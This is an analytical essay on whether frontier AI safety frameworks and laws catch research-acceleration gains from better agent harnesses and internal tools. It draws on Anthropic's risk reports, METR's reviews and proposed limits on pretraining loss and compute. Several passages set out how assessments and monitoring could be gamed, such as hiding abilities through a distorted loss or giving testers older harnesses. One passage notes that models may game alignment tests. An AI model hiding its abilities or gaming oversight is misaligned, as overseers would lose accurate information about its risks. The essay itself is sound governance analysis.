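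Two narrower clauses prompt an extra analysis. One applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The other gives Anthropic 30 days to produce an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of any model it has analysed. Both clauses compare models, so on a plain reading, a better harness that makes an already analysed model more useful requires no new analysis until the next periodic report. That report has to cover the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, which is broad enough to include a new harness.

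From October 2024, an older version of Anthropic's policy required the company to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase Davidson and colleagues had used for improvements such as scaffolding and tool use. The current policy instead requires a report at least every six months, so a harness gain shouldn't wait longer to be assessed than before, but the policy no longer gives such enhancements as a reason to reassess.

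The July revision also narrowed what counts as crossing the threshold. If overall progress is constant or slowing, Anthropic does not regard the threshold as crossed, even if it estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. For example, better tools could double the speed of research, but the company would still be below its threshold if good ideas became harder to find and cancelled out the gain. Anthropic reasons that constant or slowing progress might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration. That is defensible, but it means an assessment can miss a large tooling gain when something else slows research.

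OpenAI's wording leaves more room to count gains from a harness, because an assistant's impact on every researcher depends on its tools, and the framework covers agentic systems that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI decides what counts as "substantial". The definition is also about the effect on researchers, whereas the tests for GPT-5.2-Codex measured success on set tasks.

Google DeepMind's first condition requires that AI has already accelerated progress, so it can be met only after the fact. For earlier warning, the company uses alert thresholds, which are meant to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It also aims to test models with suitable scaffolding. A better harness would count at the next regular evaluation, but "regularly" does not specify how often evaluations happen.

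The EU code accounts for tooling gains best. It lists access to additional tools and more computing at the time of use as material changes, so adding tools to a harness could require the developer to update its report even without new weights. The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, and it includes automating AI research among the abilities that can create systemic risk. But the developer judges whether a change is material, and the code concerns models on the European market, so it is a poor fit for a harness used only inside the company.

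Under SB 53, a better harness would not require a new public report, because the model itself has not changed. The law's rules on internal use are more likely to capture the gain. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A tooling gain could appear there if the developer had assessed it. But the summaries aren't public, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers outcomes such as weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, not faster research.

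### A safety margin based on sixteen people

A launch assessment can account for later tooling gains by predicting them. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how hard it was.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tooling. The three-month window provides a safety margin, because a finding that it could not should hold through about three months of ordinary harness work.

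The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40 per cent or at zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question. The original report counted that as a no, and a later version of METR's review assumed Anthropic would correct this.

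The survey's wording leaned the same way. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that could apply if the result were positive. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the key table was for listing capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR was especially sceptical that people can judge the upper limit of what a model could do with better elicitation when they haven't spent much time with it. The same objection applies to any forecast of tooling gains made at launch, because staff know the new model least at that point and have to predict what it will do with software nobody has written yet.

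METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. If AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis, progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the direction. A better harness is more likely to produce this partial automation than to replace every researcher at once, so a test for full automation would miss it.

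METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from after the launch, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated any key field of research. METR sent Anthropic the finished review on 27 April, when the three months were nearly over.

### The August report and the factor of two

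Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day, notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with less confidence, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the risk report also covered Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic did not plan to release. An assessment tied only to public launches would have missed Model 2.

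The public report was less informative about the threshold. Brinsa compares it with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

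METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The earlier assessment was that they had not yet crossed it as of that date, and outsiders learned of METR's view 113 days after 15 July.

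Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 between the August and November estimates. According to Mowshowitz, its system card put the speedup at 1.5 or more. That figure is consistent with both estimates and is very little help in judging whether the speedup had reached a threshold of 2.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from determining whether it has.

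Better models and better tools both contributed, in unknown shares, so this case doesn't show that tooling pushed Anthropic over the threshold. It does show that, close to a threshold, a difference of 0.03 in an uncertain number can decide an assessment's result.

Anthropic's rules on outside review make this worse. The policy requires an external review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the research threshold and significant redactions prevent readers from judging for themselves. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is just below the threshold, no review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can still request one, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section on research because Anthropic had separately agreed to a wider investigation.

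Noticing late that the threshold has been crossed matters less if crossing it has few consequences. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing it commits Anthropic to pursue goals in its published safety roadmap, such as ambitious security projects. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", although it accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The main practical drawback of noticing late is probably that it delays outside scrutiny.

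### Can good testing at launch cover the gap?

The simplest defence of launch testing is that careful testers can find most of a model's ability before release. The February kernel task supports this, since Anthropic had found the second harness's much better result before the launch. METR's comparison of commercial and simple harnesses also supports it, as do the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which strong models gained little from an evolved harness on familiar terminal tasks. If the task is self-contained and the harness has no serious defects, a later harness probably won't reveal much that testers missed.

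Testers sometimes miss basic techniques. In its public record of its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked simple techniques such as making several attempts and keeping the best. It judged the risk of badly underestimating the models to be low, and started to track such gaps.

Defects of this kind can be fixed. The harder problem is that a test can't include internal tools the company hasn't built yet. An agent that finds the faulty data shuffle because of a note written in June could not have used that note in March. A fixed harness also badly understates a strong model on some tasks. On the unfamiliar games in the study by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 nearly doubled its score by writing its own tools as it played. Research on a new training method may be more like those games than like terminal tasks.

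### How large a margin would have to be

A company that stays well below the threshold can tolerate some error, and Anthropic's earlier policy relied on this. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version had specified a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It replaced the number with informal estimates.

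Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much an assessment at launch can miss. In the earlier example, a summer of better tools made algorithmic progress about 1.21 times as fast. If the company's overall pace was 1.8 times the baseline at launch, the same summer would raise it to about 2.11, past Anthropic's threshold of 2. To stay below the threshold, the company would have to start at 1.71 or less. That limit is 1.84 if the exponent on labour is 0.3 instead of 0.55, and 1.64 if it is 0.7.

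A company at 1.5 can go through one such summer between assessments without crossing the threshold, but even a small part of one would take a company at 1.97 past it. Margins therefore work only while the threshold is far away, unless the company treats a result of 1.7 as a reason to act. Anthropic's policy allows for early action because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and because it mentions that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, though it does not set any.

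### Periodic reports, change clauses and the next launch

Regular reports are the strongest part of the defence because they are published whether or not there is a new model, but the gaps between them can be long. A report can describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so a harness finished just after one coverage date could go without a published assessment for up to about seven months. Emberson estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents doubled roughly every month, which would be a 64-fold increase over six months. That trend includes moves to newer models and can't last for ever, but even a quarter of the rate would be a large change in how a company does research.

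Periodic reviews can also catch old problems late. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters against dangerous requests. The company disclosed the gap and revised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The gap concerned safeguards rather than abilities, but it shows that a problem can last most of a year even at a company that tests its models often.

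Others would argue that this matters little because new models bring most of the gain. If so, testing the company at each launch is well timed, and any tooling gain made in between will show up in the next launch assessment. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex 29 days apart, and at that rate no gain would go unexamined for long.

There is little evidence that tooling accounts for most of the gain. On the kernel task, the better harness and the newer model seem to have contributed about equally, and no public source separates their effects across a whole company. The next launch assessment will measure the tooling gain only if the testers use the tools that staff have by then. In OpenAI's December tests, the model ran in a container with the code and records for each problem, which is much less than its engineers' agents could access.

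Clauses that reopen an assessment after a substantial change could fill the remaining gap, as they don't depend on the calendar or a release. They work well for a single large improvement, such as connecting an agent to the company's whole archive of experiments, but badly for the long series of small repairs the OpenAI engineers described. Twenty changes that each raise useful output by 2 per cent raise it by 49 per cent together (1.02^20). No engineer would report any one of them as substantial, so none would reopen the assessment under a clause that considers changes separately.

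## What to assess: the model, the model with its tools, or the organisation

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met its threshold for automated research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its share listing, the company stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because the card is about a single model, while the filing is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

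Anthropic reached opposite answers because it used two units of assessment. A unit of assessment is what a company checks against a threshold. It can be as narrow as a set of weights or as wide as a whole company over several months. Between these are the model in its best harness and the internal deployment, which is a model connected to particular tools, data and permissions for a particular group of staff.

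| | Weights | Model in its best harness | Internal deployment | Company's research pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company measures | Scores in a standard harness, or prediction error on text | Scores with the tools staff have now | What a group of agents can reach and do, and who reviews it | How fast models improve compared with an earlier period |
| What starts a check | New weights | New weights or a new harness | New tools, data or permissions | A date |
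| What escapes | All tooling gains | Tools not yet built, new working habits | Gains that need no new permission | A dangerous ability in one model |
| How a company could game it | Suppress the score | Give testers an older harness | Grant broad permissions once | Pick a flattering baseline |
| Main cost | Testing each new model | Fresh test tasks for every round | Record-keeping in every team | Months of work with confidential data |
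| Safeguards it can switch on | Securing the weights, limiting release | The same, plus limits on tools | Isolation, human approval, fewer permissions | Slower research, more compute for safety, outside review |

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on a measure of the weights alone. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, the loss over N positions is

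L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of 1.39. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

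Loss has aged well as a measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also registers changes of pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models going back to 2022. The logarithm of perplexity, which is L, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. (Against a baseline that began in February, the same figures would show no acceleration.)

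No harness or internal tool can change a model's pretraining loss, and reinforcement learning comes too late to affect it. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its alignment problems, and to spend the waiting time on better training methods. The same incentive would apply to harnesses and tools, which a company could keep improving while the limit held.

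Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that companies already have good enough pretrained models to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such a system could then probably build smarter ones without breaking the proposed limit on pre-training perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could game the measure. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, even though it may be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but a subtler version might get through. If one token makes up 1 per cent of the test text and the company trains the model to give it a millionth of its proper probability, the loss rises by 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that would hide more than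 ten months of improvement at the 2026 rate. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out any abilities the company has hidden.

They also worry about overhang, their term for progress that a company has made but not yet used. If a company keeps discovering better training methods while the limit holds, it can catch up quickly once the limit ends, and someone may leak or steal the methods in the meantime. They still support the proposal because a delay is worth having unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and because companies could amend a first standard as they learned how it failed.

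A limit on accumulated training compute would be easier to check than a limit on loss. But judging by the figures in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a limit of 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

### Testing the model with the tools staff use

A company can include the harness by reporting two results for the same weights. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did something like this for forecasts. It predicted how agents would score on software repairs, hacking challenges and research engineering tasks under low and high elicitation, which differed in how far people had optimised the harness, tools and prompts. Readers could use the gap between two such numbers at launch to see how much a company expects to gain from later harness work, although the people making that forecast would have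 barely used the model.

The alternative is to repeat the test as the tools change, as with the frozen model described earlier. Suppose the model succeeds on 35 per cent of tasks, and better tools raise that rate by a twentieth of its current level each month. To distinguish the first month's gain of 1.75 percentage points from luck, by the usual standard of two standard errors, a company would need about 6,000 independent runs before the change and as many after it. Over three months the gain adds up to 5.5 points, and about 600 runs in each round would be enough. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers cost about $22 an agent-hour, so a round of 600 four-hour runs would cost about $53,000, which is cheap for an AI company.

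Finding the tasks is harder. The most realistic ones are problems that staff have already solved, such as the 20 that OpenAI used for GPT-5.2-Codex, but an agent that can search the company's notes may find the answers there. Testers could hide everything written after the problem arose, but that would also remove the newer notes whose value they want to measure. They could use fresh problems each quarter, but then a higher score might only mean that the new problems were easier. A sensible compromise would be to also run the model on the fresh problems in the previous quarter's harness, which doubles the number of runs.

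If the model is assessed with its best harness, a company could game the assessment by choosing which harness counts as best. Even an honest company can give its testers less than its staff have, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2-Codex. Outside testers could instead ask for whatever the company's heaviest users ran during the previous week. This would still miss gains from people learning which jobs to delegate, or from an engineer starting seven agents instead of one.

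### Permissions and review in each deployment

A deployment check covers what a group of agents can do inside the company and whether anyone is monitoring them. For the agent that diagnoses jumps in training loss, checks would naturally come when it first gets permission to restart a run, when it can change the training code, and when it can start experiments without asking. A company can see each of these steps without measuring the agent's ability. Chan and colleagues include lists of AI permissions among the easiest ways for companies to start tracking how automation affects oversight. They also suggest starting with how researchers spend their time and how often people use AI in high-stakes decisions.

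These measures are meant to reveal the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If a team's agents propose 150 code changes a week and its engineers can properly review 200, the gap is zero. If a better harness lets the same model propose 400, at least 200 go without a proper review, even though the weights and permissions have not changed. The gap can also open when reviewers have time to spare, because a company may skip reviews to save money or neglect them.

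Changes in permissions alone are a poor trigger for a new assessment. An agent may become much more useful without new permissions because somebody wrote better notes for it, and a team that lets its agents run anything on the cluster will never have to ask for permission again. Counting unreviewed work would catch more of these changes, but only if every team recorded it honestly. A company can still restrict agents precisely. It can withdraw one permission, require a person's approval for one kind of action, or move certain agents into an isolated environment while everyone else carries on working.

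When a restriction covers only some models, work can shift to the others, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required staff to run Astra only in research environments with higher security. Over the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

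Those figures are enough to work out roughly how large each group was. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to all others, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models went from about a quarter of the total to about a ninth, while the total itself fell by only about 2 per cent. For someone worried about what Astra agents might do in an insecure environment, the restriction achieved a lot. Someone worried about the speed of research would have seen almost all the computing continue.

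A chip-hour spent on a weaker model may well teach researchers less, though, so computing isn't the same as progress. The figures cover only reinforcement learning in a single week. Their starting point was also unusual, because OpenAI had paused that training on its latest models for two weeks after the July incident, and most of the Astra work in the days before 7 August was testing security improvements. OpenAI still concludes more generally that compute under new controls will move to other uses within the company, so people discussing the pace of AI should also discuss where that compute goes.

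### A year with two launches

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of a check matters when only tools are improving. A company finishes new models in January and December, with none in between. In January its pace of progress is 1.4 times its baseline, and better tools raise that pace by 5 per cent a month. Its threshold, like Anthropic's, is twice the baseline pace.

| | July | August | September | October | November | December |
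| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace in that month | 1.88 | 1.97 | 2.07 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.39 |
| Average over the last six months | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 2.03 | 2.13 |

The company crosses its threshold in September. If it estimates its pace only at launches, it finds out in December, three months late, after making as much progress as it would in six and a half months at the baseline rate. If it instead checks every quarter, it finds out in October, one month late, after about two baseline months of progress.

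This assumes that the company can measure its pace in a given month. It has no finished models to score between January and December, so it has to estimate the pace from code output, the time researchers save, or the share of work that AI leads. These estimates vary a lot from month to month, so a careful company would probably average them. With a six-month average, the company passes its October check with a figure of 1.93. The average goes above 2 in November, so the December launch check detects the crossing first, and the next quarterly check, in January, is four months late. A quarterly schedule is therefore an improvement only if the measure responds quickly.

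Random error makes it worse. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, or a standard error of about 16 per cent. If the company's monthly figures had errors that large, it would have about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm in July and a 30 per cent chance of a figure below 2 in October.

The company could do better by acting on the trend. In July it knows that the pace has risen from 1.62 in April to 1.88, and it can estimate September's pace by simple extrapolation. The extrapolation works here because the gains are perfectly steady. Real gains could stall when review or compute runs short, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Lorica adds that much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so a company's pace on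 more open-ended work could be quite different.

### Indicators for a whole company

People who propose measuring a whole company mostly do so because they are dissatisfied with benchmarks. Chan and colleagues object that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose research ideas. It is also unclear how far a high score translates into real productivity, and there is hardly any data on consequences, such as how often human reviewers miss an AI's mistakes.

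Chan and colleagues' metrics cover every unit in the table. Tests of research ability and controlled comparisons of people with and without AI assess the model and its tools, while headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending describe the company. The capital share is the part of the research budget spent on computing and other equipment instead of people. A company that spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on researchers has a capital share of 80 per cent. The share should rise as agents take over work that people used to do, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so Chan and colleagues want several measures side by side. For example, they would be much more worried if high-stakes use of AI and defects in AI-generated work rose together than if either rose alone.

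Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting of compute, capital share, high-stakes uses of AI and subversion incidents, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate headcount and compute from public sources.

Toner and colleagues arrive at a similar range of indicators, from broad measures of ability through research benchmarks to signs of automation inside companies, because outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release and the first transparency laws did not focus on automated research. But they doubt that better data will end the argument, since experts who expect an acceleration and experts who expect a plateau hold different assumptions about how AI research works and can both read the same numbers as support. For example, someone who sees compute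 as the main limit could see the invented company's code output rising and still predict that its pace would level off by spring.

The developers have offered some data themselves. Anthropic provides measures of AI-led research, agent oversight and compute allocation because, it says, the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor these figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI goes further on one point, arguing that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. METR had already made a similar recommendation in its comments on the US government's AI action plan, which was to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research. It separately recommended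 mandatory reports of training runs and deployments above a certain scale.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much of the discussion about auditing comes too early, because an auditor needs a claim that evidence can confirm or refute, and companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There is also no settled way to measure that risk, and a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Cotra, who was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that others can work out what a good standard would be. The argument applies to the research threshold too. The claim that the pace has not doubled is hard to audit because it depends on a baseline, an index and a judgement about causes, and experts who can't see all three have little basis for disputing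 it.

An outside assessment of a whole company also takes a lot of work. Doing an assessment like METR's of Anthropic four times a year would take more than two full-time people per company, not counting the staff who gather data and sit for interviews.

### Counting compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes assessing a company by how it uses its chips. Each company would log every workload in a database, recording the GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose, such as research, serving customers or monitoring. It would then adjust for differences between chips, label each workload as capabilities research or something else, and publish the share of compute used for each. In the paper's example, an unrestricted company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, and a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20 per cent.

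This proposal can trigger a safeguard that no test of a single model can, because moving compute away from capabilities research should slow every project. It can also be manipulated. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown under pressure, since companies would have strong reasons to find loopholes, and the line between capabilities research and other research needs to be drawn carefully. They think additional auditing could keep the error around 6 per cent.

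Tooling gains are a more basic problem for a compute limit, because better tools let a company do more research with the same chips. Greenblatt's formula for the speed of algorithmic progress is U^0.55 × K^0.45, where U is researcher uplift and K is experimental compute. If the whole capabilities share counted as experimental compute, cutting it from 66 to 20 per cent would reduce that speed to about 58 per cent of what it had been. Multiplying uplift by about 2.7 would restore it. The summer of tool-building that raised uplift from 2 to 2.83 would cancel a 35 per cent cut in experimental compute. A compute limit can therefore slow a company at first and stop doing so a year later, even if the company logs its compute use correctly.

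### The case for keeping the model as the unit

A company can secure a model's weights, restrict who uses them or refuse to release them, and it knows when it has done so. OpenAI was able to impose its August restrictions quickly because they applied to a named class of models. Knowing that a company's pace has reached 2.07 doesn't show which model to secure or which agents to isolate. Most of the dangerous abilities in safety frameworks, such as help with biological weapons, also belong to particular models. A developer could improve its models slowly and still have one that needs strong protection.

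Anyone with access to a released model can also rerun the same tasks and dispute the result. To judge a company's pace, outsiders have to rely on whoever was allowed inside, as happened with the assessment of Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but readers still can't check the conclusion. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

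Company-wide measures also reflect changes in compute and staffing. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that triples its compute for experiments raises its overall pace to 1.43 times the baseline even if its researchers become no more productive. With nearly eight times the compute, the pace would double without any help from AI. Hiring can have a similar effect. Anthropic's policy addresses this with a test of whether AI is plausibly the cause. Applying the test requires someone to separate the causes, and METR could offer only a tentative guess.

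How damaging that is depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it is meant to give people enough time to respond to new abilities, the cause of the acceleration hardly matters, because a pace of 2 halves that time whether it comes from chips or agents. The cause matters a lot if the threshold is meant to show when people are losing control of the research, and the amount of unreviewed work would then be a better warning than the pace.

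The other two arguments for assessing the model concern the safeguard and the test, and neither requires a launch to trigger the assessment. The invented company could estimate its pace every quarter and treat July's 1.88 as a reason to retest its January model in the tools its researchers were using that week. Outside evaluators could repeat that test if they had access to the same harness. Any new restrictions would still apply to particular weights, but the company would have examined those weights five months before its next launch.
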